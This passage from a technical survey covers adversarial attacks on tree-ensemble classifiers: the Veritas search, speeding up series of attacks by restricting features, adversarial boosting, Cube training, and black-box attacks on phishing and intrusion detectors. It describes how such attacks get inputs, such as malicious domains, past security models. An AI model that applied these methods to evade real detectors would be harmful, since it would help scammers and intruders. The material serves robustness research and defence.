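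These percentages measure Veritas as a verifier, by how much of the distance to the nearest adversarial example it can prove safe. They don't measure how far away its own adversarial examples are, so they can't be compared with the leaf-tuple attack's optimality ratios, which measure how much farther away that attack's examples are than the nearest one. The experiments also don't include the leaf-tuple attack.

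The solver's times also differ from those in the leaf-tuple experiments; on MNIST, it takes 30 seconds instead of 375. Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rates of their own models, and the average minimal distance is 10.4 grey levels instead of fewer than four, so the models in the two studies are quite different. Devos and colleagues also note that the solver performs better with current software than earlier work reported.

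The earlier preprint, the first version of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, has some evidence on how well Veritas works as an attack. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) trained an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth five. They ran a ten-step binary search on each of 1,260 pairs of a digit image and a wrong class, with a limit of ten seconds per step. In 99% of cases, Veritas proved that it had found the minimal distance by finding an adversarial example for one budget and ruling out any for a slightly smaller one, with only one whole grey level between the two. The model is much smaller than the one in the later tests, where the average lower bound on MNIST is 14.5% too low.

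### Stopping early

A user can stop Veritas at any time and keep the bounds it has reached. The exact solver also produces bounds as it runs, but they are not very useful until the end. The solver ran for 114 hours over all seven datasets, and stopping each run once its two bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and its answer was within 20% of the exact distance in 82% of cases.

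Graph merging is hard to stop at a chosen time because each level of merging takes much longer than the one before. On ten inputs from covtype, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds, with no setting in between. At four levels, the verifier ran out of its 8 GiB of memory after eight and a half minutes. The first level is very fast, though, so graph merging can do better than Veritas on the image data and on webspam when the time limit is a fraction of a second.

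The budget around a victim rules out most leaves, which keeps most of these problems manageable. The preprint also tested harder problems. For each of four datasets, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random sets of limits on the features and searched for the model's highest score within each set. The models had 25 to 500 trees, and each search had 30 seconds and four gigabytes of memory. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as graph merging did. On three of the datasets, its lower bound on the maximum was at least half its upper bound in more than 95% of cases. On the fourth, HIGGS, this was true in 69% of cases.

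### Other questions for the same search

The search needs only a set of limits and a score to maximise, so it can also answer questions unrelated to attacks. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a football shot will score, then used Veritas to find the best places to shoot from outside the penalty area. Some of the answers were sensible positions in front of the goal, but others were next to the corner flags.

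The second group results from the training data, which contain 11 shots from within five metres of the corner spots, eight of them goals. Annotators had probably labelled most kicks from there as passes or crosses, and called them shots only when they went in or forced a save. A search for the model's highest output finds such flaws because it does not exclude unusual inputs.

Veritas can also search for two inputs at once and maximise the difference between their scores. If the two inputs may differ only in a protected attribute such as sex, a large difference in scores suggests that the model is unfair. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use Veritas to check whether the actions chosen by a tree ensemble can lead to an unsafe state.

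### More than two classes

When a model has several classes, an attacker may want it to predict one particular class. For each other class, the usual method builds a two-class model from the difference between that class's score and the target's, then searches it for an input where the target class scores higher.

Devos et al. (2024) show that separate searches can mislead. In their example, a small forest gives three classes the scores 15, 6 and 18 for one input and 16, 20 and 8 for another. The first class beats the second on the first input and the third on the second input, so each search succeeds, but the forest never predicts the first class for any input.

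Their solution is to search over all the classes together and maximise the target's score minus the highest rival score. For a partial tuple, the estimate is the highest score the target could still reach minus the largest of the rivals' lowest possible scores. This estimate is never too low, because it uses the target's best case and every rival's worst case.

They tested both methods on seven datasets with 136,000 pairs of an input and a target class. On the six real datasets, the separate searches were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted models and 9% to 27% for random forests. In these cases, every search found an input, but none of those inputs belonged to the target class.

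The paper's introduction overstates the problem by calling these results incorrect and applying them to robustness checking in general. The results are inconclusive, since running the inputs through the full model shows that the attack has not succeeded. The problem is also limited to attacks with a chosen target. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction needs just one other class to score higher than the original, and the separate searches check this correctly.

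Searching over all classes at once is slower for boosted models because it involves every tree instead of only those for two classes. On MNIST it averaged 0.84 seconds, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the separate searches. In a forest, all classes share the same trees, and the combined search was sometimes faster. Devos and colleagues kept the models small, with 5 to 40 trees per class or forest, to avoid timeouts.

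The 2024 version also saves work by skipping trees that have only one leaf left within reach. In the three-tree example with a budget of 1.5, the search has to choose a leaf only in tree A, since B1 and C1 are the only leaves of their trees within reach.

### What the memory buys

The leaf-tuple attack stores one tuple and the boxes of its leaves, and discards every neighbour it rejects. Veritas has to keep a list of all the partial tuples it hasn't ruled out, because any of them may lead to the best score. Extending one tuple can add as many new ones as the next tree has leaves, up to 256 at depth eight. In the worst case, the list grows exponentially with the number of trees.

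Memory was not a problem on the seven datasets. Devos and colleagues limited Veritas to one gibibyte, and it never used more than 150 mebibytes, while graph merging often failed with four gibibytes. But the searches were short, and each covered only a small neighbourhood of one input. A larger perturbation budget puts more leaves in reach and makes the list grow faster.

In return, when Veritas empties its list without success, the attacker knows that further searching won't help and can move on to another victim or a larger budget. This is of little use to someone who needs only one reasonably close example from a large model. They can use the leaf-tuple attack, which doesn't have to rule anything out.

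Large random forests may be harder for Veritas than the boosted models in these tests. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that exact verification took about ten times as long on forests as on boosted trees, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. In the leaf-tuple experiments, by contrast, the exact solver was fast on forests. The 2025 measurements used a MILP solver on models of differing depth and size, so they don't show how Veritas would do. Veritas's own tests used forests of at most 40 trees.

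## Reusing earlier attacks when many inputs must be attacked

The attacks described so far treat every input as a new problem, but many uses call for thousands of attacks on the same model. For example, some domain-name registries use a model to flag registrations that look malicious, and a scammer may need to get many domains past it. Cascioli and colleagues speed up such a series by using the first few hundred attacks to learn which features are worth changing, then changing only those features in later attacks.

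Earlier attacks can be used to shrink the model before running an existing attack method on new inputs. Cascioli and colleagues tried this with the exact MILP solver and Veritas.

### Attacks on one model keep changing the same features

Cascioli and colleagues used the exact solver to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two models, one trained on MNIST and one on webspam, and counted how often each feature changed. On both datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. (The paper's slides give 10–15%.) Many features never changed.

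This pattern is partly trivial, because changing a feature that no tree tests, such as a corner pixel that is always black in digit images, can't affect the model's output. Fixing such a feature doesn't simplify the model, so the speedup must come from features that the trees test but attacks rarely need to change.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. It computes the least-effort changes that get phishing sites past several models, using data with 30 features that each take three possible values. Three features account for 82% of changes on XGBoost, 85% on a random forest and 89% on another boosted model. However, the search assigned low effort to changing features such as link structure and high effort to changing features such as the age of the domain, which already favours a small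 set. The share was even higher for logistic regression, at 96%, so the concentration is not specific to trees.

### Choosing the features and cutting the trees

The method of Cascioli and colleagues has five steps:

1. Attack 100 inputs without restrictions, and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that changed most often.
3. Attack the next 100 inputs, changing only the selected features. Where this fails, run the full attack to see whether the restricted one missed an adversarial example.
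4. If it missed too many, enlarge the subset to 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the features, testing each size on 100 new inputs. If 30% is still not enough, use 40% without a test.
5. For every remaining input, fix all the other features at the input's own values, cut the branches that this makes unreachable, and attack the smaller ensemble.

(The published pseudocode has a slip in the formula that picks the inputs for each round. Taken literally, it picks none for the first round.)

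To cut a tree, the method deletes each split on a fixed feature, along with the branch that the victim's value for that feature rules out. Every allowed input has the same value, so none can reach that branch. The cut ensemble depends on the victim, so each victim needs its own.

In the three-tree example, suppose that only x1 is free and x2 stays at the victim's value of 2:

| Tree | Leaves before | Leaves after |
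|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2, A3 | A1 if x1 ≤ 3, A2 otherwise |
| B | B1, B2 | B1 if x1 ≤ 8, B2 otherwise |
| C | C1, C2 | C1 always |

The cut ensemble scores −2 when x1 is at most 8 and +0.5 above that. With an L∞ budget of 2, x1 must stay below 4, so the cut ensemble has no adversarial example. The full ensemble has one just past (3, 3), at a distance of only 1, but reaching it requires changing x2.

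With a budget of 7, the attack on the cut ensemble succeeds just past (8, 2), which also flips the full ensemble.

### What success and failure prove

An adversarial example for the cut ensemble always works on the full one. Let x be the victim and x′ the example found:

1. Both inputs have the same values on all the fixed features.
2. At every deleted split, the test is on a fixed feature, so both inputs would have taken the branch that the method kept.
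3. At every remaining split, the cut tree applies the same test as the full tree.
4. Each input therefore reaches the same leaf in the cut tree as in the full tree, and gets the same ensemble score.
5. The cut ensemble puts x and x′ in different classes, so the full ensemble does too.

The distance is also the same, because the method changes the trees and not the inputs.

A failed attack rules out, at most, adversarial examples within the budget that leave the fixed features unchanged. Examples within the budget that change those features may still exist, as the example with a budget of 2 shows. If the attack ran out of time, it may have missed examples of the first kind too.

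The "mixed" version runs the full attack whenever the attack on the cut ensemble fails. It limits the first attempt to one second for the exact solver and 0.1 seconds for Veritas, compared with one minute for the full attack. The mixed version finds an adversarial example whenever the full attack would have found one, so its only disadvantage is the time spent on failed first attempts.

### Testing whether the subset misses too much

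A smaller subset removes more of the ensemble but misses more adversarial examples. Cascioli and colleagues accept a subset when they are 90% confident that it misses an existing adversarial example on fewer than 25% of the inputs.

The test calculates the probability of seeing at most the observed number of misses in a sample of 100 inputs if the true miss rate were 25%. Because the method may run four tests, it divides the 10% risk of error equally among them, leaving 2.5% for each. At a true rate of 25%, the chance of 16 or fewer misses is about 2.1%, and the chance of 17 or fewer is about 3.8%. A subset therefore passes if it misses at most 16 of the 100 inputs.

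The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a finite set without replacement, so it assumes that the test inputs are a random sample. If an attacker worked through one type of input before moving on to another, the subset could be wrong for the second type and the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover the final subset of 40%, which the method uses without testing. The method used this subset in 17 of 300 runs.

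The speedup does not depend much on setting the threshold at exactly 25%. For Veritas on a boosted model of the miniboone dataset, thresholds of 10% and 25% both made the mixed version 6.3 times as fast as the full attack. At 5%, the subset grew and the speedup fell to 3.7 times. At 50%, the speedup fell to 1.9 times unless the required confidence was 95%, because too many inputs needed the full attack when the subset was small.

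### How much time it saves

Cascioli and colleagues trained XGBoost models, random forests and GROOT forests on each of ten two-class datasets with 33 to 784 features. GROOT, an algorithm from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), accounts for possible attacks when it chooses each split. The ensembles had 50 trees, except that random forests and GROOT forests had 25 when attacked with the exact solver, which was too slow on larger forests. Each run attacked 10,000 test inputs.

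On average, attacking only the cut ensemble was 9 times as fast as the full attack, and the mixed version was 4 times as fast. A few very large speedups raise these averages. Across the 60 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the median speedup was 5.7 for the cut ensemble and just under 3 for the mixed version.

The highest speedups, 36.2x for the cut ensemble and 20.5x for the mixed version, come from Veritas on a GROOT forest for Fashion-MNIST. The table shows how much the results vary. "Found" is the share of existing adversarial examples that the attack on the cut ensemble finds.

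| Attack and model | Dataset | Full attack | Speedup, cut | Speedup, mixed | Features used | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas, GROOT | Fashion-MNIST | 32 min | 36.2 | 20.5 | 5.5% | 98% |
| Veritas, forest | roadsafety | 41 min | 33.5 | 3.1 | 19% | 89% |
| Veritas, forest | vehicle | 43 min | 9.1 | 1.1 | 23% | 67% |
| Exact, boosted | MNIST | 24 min | 6.9 | 5.1 | 9% | 96% |
| Exact, GROOT | roadsafety | 6.7 min | 4.4 | 1.6 | 35% | 81% |
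| Exact, boosted | HIGGS | 3.3 h | 4.1 | 1.8 | 18% | 80% |
| Veritas, boosted | Fashion-MNIST | 44 s | 1.4 | 1.3 | 9% | 96% |

The largest gains are on models that are slow to attack. Cutting the trees saves little when Veritas already takes only four milliseconds per input, as on the boosted Fashion-MNIST model. On MNIST, the full attack's run time also grew much faster than that of the other two as trees were added or made deeper.

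The roadsafety forest shows why the mixed version can lose most of the gain. Attacking the cut ensemble takes 1.2 minutes for all the inputs, and 11.6% of them then need the full attack. This adds nearly 12 minutes, compared with the 4.7 it would add if these inputs were typical, so the inputs that the subset fails on take about two and a half times as long as the average input.

On average, the subset contained 17% of the features, and the restricted attack wrongly reported that no adversarial example existed for 7.5% of the inputs. The highest rate was 17.1%, below the limit of 25%. These error rates exclude timeouts. On the vehicle forest, another 15.6% of the restricted searches ran out of time, which is why the attack found only 67% of the adversarial examples. Counting both errors and timeouts, the restricted attack missed more than 25% in three of the 60 combinations. The mixed version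 finds the examples that the restricted attack missed.

The speedup also depends on the time limit. For Veritas on the Fashion-MNIST forest, the mixed version was 3.2 times as fast as the full attack with a limit of 0.01 seconds, and 2.3 times as fast with the 0.1 seconds used in the main tests. With a limit of one second, the gain almost disappeared. Cascioli and colleagues note that tuning the limit for each model would take more time than it saves.

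### The examples are farther away

On the cut ensemble, the exact solver finds the closest adversarial example that changes only the selected features, which makes it an approximate attack. These are the average L∞ distances on the boosted models for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Exact minimum | Cut ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 0.021 | 3.5 |
| roadsafety | 0.005 | 0.014 | 2.8 |
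| vehicle | 0.017 | 0.045 | 2.6 |
| covtype | 0.018 | 0.038 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.034 | 0.056 | 1.6 |
| HIGGS | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.4 |

The mixed version has nearly the same problem, because it keeps the first adversarial example it finds and runs the full attack only if it finds none. So it is safe for checking whether an adversarial example exists within a budget, but not for measuring the minimal distance.

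On the GROOT forest for roadsafety, the cut ensemble's average is 0.075, below the exact minimum of 0.092. The restricted attack cannot go below the exact minimum on any single input, but its average can be lower because it leaves out the inputs on which the attack failed. Those inputs probably have the most distant adversarial examples.

The restriction has little effect on the distance of the examples Veritas finds, because in these tests Veritas only maximises the score within the distance budget. On the boosted MNIST model, its full attack returns examples at an average distance of 0.289, just inside the budget of 0.3 and nearly 50 times the minimum. Using the cut ensemble lowers the average slightly, to 0.253.

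Cascioli and colleagues also report that Veritas is 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack on four datasets, with the same success rate. On MNIST, 10,000 attacks take 0.8 minutes instead of 48. But the leaf-tuple attack uses its time to move an adversarial example closer to the victim, while Veritas only has to find one within the budget. The comparison is useful to someone who needs any adversarial example within a fixed budget, but it doesn't show which attack reaches a given distance sooner.

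### When the idea should fail

The method only helps when some features can be ignored. Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features.

Robust training might seem likely to defeat it, since it aims to remove the fragile features that attacks exploit. The GROOT forests test this, and the average speedups are higher on them than on the other models:

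| Model | Cut ensemble | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Random forest | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| GROOT forest | 11.4 | 4.9 |

The main reason is probably that the full attack is slower on robust forests, which leaves more time to save. Attacks on robust forests do not always concentrate on fewer features than attacks on ordinary ones. With the exact solver, the subset for Fashion-MNIST shrinks from 14% of the features on the ordinary forest to 5% on the GROOT forest, but the subset for roadsafety grows from 27% to 35%. On the roadsafety GROOT forest, about a third of the inputs need the full attack, and the mixed version is only 1.6 times as fast.

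A harder case would be a model built to spread its reliance over many features. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues train such forests in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020). To resist an attacker who can change b features, they randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each. Changing b features can then affect at most b of these trees, which is a minority. They repeat this with new random groups to get a larger forest.

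With b = 2, for example, there are five trees. If all five classify the victim correctly, no subset of two features can flip the majority. A larger subset can flip it only if it includes features from at least three groups. But on MNIST even the smallest subset has about 39 pixels, so spreading the features over a few groups might not be enough to defeat the method. Cascioli and colleagues did not test forests of this kind, so it is still unknown how much the method depends on models relying on a few features.

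### Other ways to reuse work or restrict the search

Attacks can also share work between different budgets for the same input. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* searches for the budget at which an attacker can flip about 10% of a forest's correct predictions, so it checks the same inputs at many budgets. The search stores the closest adversarial example found so far for each input. If that example is at distance 0.03, the input needs no further check at any larger budget. At smaller budgets, the solver starts from the stored example.

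The same work also estimates the budget on a smaller forest first. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. Once the forest had enough trees, adding more had little effect on the estimated budget. Tree depth affected the estimate more, so the small forest's trees must be about as deep as the large forest's.

*Compressing Tree Ensembles through Level-wise Optimization and Pruning* (Devos, Martens and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the ensemble once for all inputs, partly because large ensembles are hard to verify. The method removes subtrees and whole trees as long as performance on validation data falls by less than half a percentage point. An adversarial example for the compressed ensemble may not fool the original. This doesn't matter if the owner deploys the compressed version.

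Sometimes the attacker's situation determines which features are free to change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests models that detect network intrusions, where an attacker controls only some of the measured traffic features. The study ran the exact MILP formulation with only those features free and budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, on up to 200 traffic flows per attack family in each of five runs. The tree ensembles resisted the attack almost completely, which surprised the researchers because they knew that dedicated attacks can evade such models. In this setting, a proof that no adversarial example exists is conclusive, because the features held fixed in the search are ones the attacker cannot change.

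## Fast attacks in robust training and in robustness tests

Fast attacks are useful to model builders as well as attackers. Builders can train on the adversarial examples an attack finds to try to make the model harder to fool, or they can measure robustness by counting the test inputs whose predictions it changes. Both uses require many attacks, so exact solvers are often too slow.

### Adversarial boosting

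Boosting adds one tree at a time, which lets a developer attack the unfinished model before each new tree. Kantchelian and colleagues call this "adversarial boosting" and tested it on handwritten 2s and 6s. Each round has three steps:

1. Attack all 11,876 training images with symbolic prediction, changing up to 28 pixels in each.
2. Add the changed images to the originals, with their correct labels.
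3. Train the next tree on the combined set.

This attack tries to make the margin as small as possible, even after the prediction flips. The margin is the ensemble score, signed to be positive when the model is right. The limit of 28 pixels is the width of an image. Kantchelian and colleagues judged that changing so few of the 784 pixels can't make a 2 look like a 6, so the original label still applies.

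Training used more than 11 million changed images across 1,000 rounds, but each tree was fitted to at most 24,000 images. Each round used new changed images because adding a tree alters which pixels are worth attacking.

The hardened model needed trees of depth six instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted model. The difference is about one of the 1,990 test images, which Kantchelian and colleagues had also used to tune every model. The result suggests that hardening did not harm accuracy, but not that it helped.

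The hardened model appeared harder to fool under L0 than the support vector machine, the most robust of the seven original models, but it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

The evidence of weakness is more certain than the evidence of robustness. The ordinary model's distances are exact minima. The hardened model's distances come from adversarial examples that the solver found, so its true minima cannot be higher. The L0 comparison with the support vector machine compares two upper bounds, so it may be wrong.

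A likely reason for the mixed result is that an L0 attack can change a pixel by any amount. Training against it rewards a model for relying on many pixels, but not for keeping its thresholds far from the pixels' values. Two simplified models show the difference:

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel decides, and its threshold is 0.5 away | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 59 pixels vote, and each threshold is 0.01 away | 30 | 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.01 |

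The second model is 30 times harder to fool under L0 and 50 times easier under L∞.

### Starting the exact solver from a fast answer

The solver was still searching for the hardened model's exact minimal distances after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the fast attack's answer and let it run for an hour to improve on that answer.

This "warm start" helps because the solver divides the problem into smaller ones and discards those that can't beat its best answer. If it already has an adversarial example with 20 changed pixels, it can discard any subproblem that needs at least 20 changes. Its final answer also can't be worse than the one it started from. But the solver still has to prove that no closer example exists, which can take most of the time.

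The starting answer should suit the distance the solver minimises. In the three-tree example, symbolic prediction's answer is already optimal under L0, so the solver could not improve it. Under L1, an attack designed for that distance would probably give a better starting answer.

### Training against the Cube attack

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, wanted models that resist L∞ changes. For comparison with their own training method, they needed an attack that was fast enough to run in every boosting round. They developed Cube, the random search that Zhang and colleagues later compared with the leaf-tuple attack. With a distance budget of ε, each iteration works as follows:

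1. For each feature, choose a change of −2ε, 0 or +2ε at random. In their experiments, the probabilities were 25%, 50% and 25%.
2. Add the changes to the current point, then move any feature that is now more than ε from the victim's value back to that limit.
3. Keep the new point if its margin is lower. Otherwise, return to the previous point.

The inputs within an L∞ budget form a cube, and a step of 2ε is just enough to move a feature from one side to the other. The search therefore concentrates on the corners. Andriushchenko and Hein write that the result always lies at a corner, but a feature that no accepted step changes keeps the victim's value.

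In the three-tree example, with victim (2, 2) and a budget of 1.5, the prediction flips only if both features rise. Raising one alone leaves the score at −2, and the attack rejects these moves because they don't lower the margin. It must therefore raise both in the same iteration, which has a probability of 1 in 16. The attack succeeds 48% of the time within ten iterations and 72% within twenty. Feature tweaking finds this flip immediately by using leaf A3's conditions.

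The Cube attack can also miss adversarial examples inside the cube, such as those where a pixel's value must lie in a narrow interval. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this unlikely for small budgets.

In training against the attack, each new tree was fitted to equal numbers of original and attacked inputs. The attack ran for ten iterations per round, starting from the changes found in the previous round.

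Their own method uses a bound instead of an attack. For each training input, it adds up the values of each tree's worst reachable leaf, as the simple verifier in the first section does. Training that improves this total also improves a guarantee, while training against an attack improves the model only on the changes the attack found.

The table compares boosted models with trees of depth four. The robust error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong or that some change within the budget can flip. Andriushchenko and Hein calculated it exactly with the MILP solver. (For the ordinary cod-rna model, the paper gives both 37.6% and 41.6%. The lower number matches the Cube attack's result, so the table uses the higher one.)

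| Dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Trained on Cube | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 81.0% | 27.0% | 6.6% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 46.8% | 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 41.6% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| MNIST, 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 90.7% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 99.8% | 14.1% | 8.0% |
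| traffic signs, 100 vs roadworks | 8/255 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| traffic signs, 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 31.4% | 26.7% | 20.9% |

Training on the Cube attack reduced the robust error on seven of the eight datasets, sometimes greatly. Training on the bound gave a lower robust error on all eight and usually raised the error on unchanged inputs less. On MNIST 1 against 5, the error on unchanged inputs rose from 0.1% to 1.3% with Cube training, but only to 0.2% with the bound.

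The thresholds help explain the gain from the bound. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are completely black or white, with values of 0 or 1. Ordinary training puts many thresholds close to these values, so a slight change to a pixel can cross them. Training on the bound puts nearly all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of at most 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across them. Cube training moves many thresholds into the middle but leaves some near 0 or 1.

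Andriushchenko and Hein chose the number of trees by validation performance. The Cube-trained models had 1 to 40 trees, compared with 9 to 148 for those trained on the bound. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that training on attacks may not suit models built one tree at a time. Adversarial boosting had used 1,000 trees, but the evidence that it produces robust models comes from a single L0 task.

### Retraining once on attacked data

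A simpler approach is to train a model, attack it once on its training data, and train a new model on that data plus the adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues tried this with single trees and random forests on nine datasets, adding only adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.3.

They compared it with two other defences. Robust splitting, another method from 2019, estimates the effect of an attack when choosing each split. Adversarial pruning removes the fewest training examples needed to leave examples of different classes well separated. The table gives the distance at which an attack succeeds on the defended model, divided by the distance on the ordinary one. A ratio above 1 means the defence helped.

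| Defence | Single trees, median (range) | Forests, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining once | 1.11 (0.85–2.36) | 1.03 (0.87–1.19) |
| Robust splitting | 2.33 (1.09–5.86) | 1.12 (0.92–1.92) |
| Adversarial pruning | 2.37 (1.19–4.51) | 1.77 (1.04–3.59) |

Retraining had almost no effect on forests and mixed effects on single trees. Six of the nine single trees and six of the nine forests became at least slightly more robust. Yang and colleagues say that retraining usually makes classifiers less robust, which is true of the nearest-neighbour classifiers they also tested but not of the trees or forests.

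One likely problem is that the new trees have different thresholds. The added examples sit just past the old model's thresholds and may be far from the new model's weak points. Adversarial boosting and Cube training avoid this by attacking the current model in every round.

The results for forests are less certain than those for single trees because Yang and colleagues used an exact attack on the trees but the approximate region-based attack on the forests. The approximate attack can overshoot the minimum by very different amounts on ordinary and robust models, so the ratios for forests may be too high or too low.

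### How a weak attack flatters a model

A common robustness test measures a model's accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after each one is attacked within a fixed distance budget. A failed attack counts in the model's favour even if a stronger attack would have succeeded.

Suppose a model classifies ten test inputs correctly, and their minimal distances are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. An attack always finds an adversarial example, but at exactly twice the minimal distance:

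| Budget | True accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.08 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.12 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 50% |

Every input has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.20, but half of the inputs pass the test at that budget. The measured accuracy at any budget equals the true accuracy at half that budget.

An error of this size is realistic. On the australian dataset, the black-box attack that Yang and colleagues ran on a single tree found distances that averaged about twice the minimum. But the effect on measured accuracy depends on the budget. If every minimal distance were below 0.05, an attack that found distances twice the minimum would still change the prediction for every input within a budget of 0.10, so its error wouldn't affect the measured accuracy.

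Andriushchenko and Hein show the effect on trained models by running the Cube attack and the exact solver on the same trees. On the ordinary model for MNIST 1 against 5, the Cube attack found a robust error of 59.1%, while the exact value was 90.7%. For the model trained on the bound, both methods gave 1.3%. A test with the Cube attack alone would therefore understate how much the training had helped.

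A weak attack can even put models in the wrong order. These are the robust errors for the models that tell the 100 sign from the roadworks sign, with trees of depth eight:

| Training | Measured with Cube | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| On the Cube attack | **6.1%** | 13.3% |
| On the bound | 10.5% | **10.6%** |

The Cube-trained model looks like the best of the three under the Cube attack, but the attack misses more than half of that model's errors. It is nearly exact on the other two models. Training on an attack can remove the weaknesses the attack finds while leaving others, so a developer should test a hardened model with a different attack or an exact solver.

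### Black-box attacks on security models

Several recent studies measure the robustness of tree models without using the tree structure. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (July 2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing sites and malicious network traffic. The models had 100 or 200 trees and 10 to 83 features.

They used three black-box attacks. ZOO estimates the slope of the score by changing each feature slightly. Square, like Cube, makes random changes and keeps those that help. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class to search along the border between classes. The largest L∞ budget was 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. The table gives each model's accuracy without an attack and its average accuracy across ten budgets from zero to that maximum. A lower average means a stronger attack.

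| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
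| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

ZOO makes XGBoost look almost invulnerable on three of the four datasets. ZOO's slope estimates are usually zero because XGBoost's score is a step function. On the phishing data, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 didn't change ZOO's result against XGBoost.

Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that Square should be the main test for tree models and that studies should report the strongest attack available. This is good advice, but Square made only 150 queries per attack, and the study doesn't show how close it came to the true worst case. The choice of attack also affects which model looks more robust. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost is less robust than the forest under Square but far more robust under HopSkipJump.

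A structure-aware attack could have quickly narrowed this uncertainty. An input survives a given budget only if its minimal distance exceeds that budget, so one distance per input gives the results for all ten budgets. On boosted models with 100 to 160 trees, the leaf-tuple attack took at most about 0.05 seconds per input, and its average L∞ distances were 14% to 25% above the minimum. At 0.05 seconds each, the study's 300 test inputs per model would take about 15 seconds. Veritas could then check the inputs that survived and prove some of them safe.

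Reading the trees might also explain why XGBoost did so much worse than the forest on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarev say those features have two or three possible values. A threshold halfway between a binary feature's values is at least one standard deviation from both, far outside the budget, but a tiny change can cross a threshold right next to one of the values. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the threshold's position depends on the software. The gap between the models could therefore come partly from changes that no real website could make, such as lowering a binary feature from 1 to 0.99.

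Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained their models once, adding Square examples equal to a quarter of the training data. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under Square rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while the forest's fell by 0.049. The large gain may overstate the improvement in robustness, as it did for the traffic-sign model, because the same attack supplied both the training examples and the test. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost's accuracy also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO, which suggests that some of the added robustness there was real.

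### Examples made for a neural network

Another way to attack trees is to make adversarial examples for a neural network and hope that they transfer to the trees. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, June 2026) used this method against a random forest trained on more than a million network flows of 12 types.

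They attacked two neural networks with FGSM and PGD, which follow the gradient in one step or many, and gave the forest the examples made for one of the networks. The budgets are in standard deviations, and these are the results for FGSM:

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network used to make the forest's examples | 99.1% | 95.5% | 56.1% | 49.5% |
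| Second network (LSTM) | 99.4% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the forest's sharp thresholds make it brittle, and they recommend the first network instead. The comparison favours the forest, because it was tested on examples made to attack other models, while the networks were tested with attacks designed for them. If the results are correct, an attack that used the structure of the trees could only make the forest look worse.

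But the forest's flat accuracy is suspicious. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test data, so a model that called every flow benign would have almost exactly the same accuracy. That model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the classes, would be 0.114, and the forest's F1 scores under FGSM were 0.112 to 0.116. The forest seems to have stopped distinguishing between types of traffic once the inputs changed at all.

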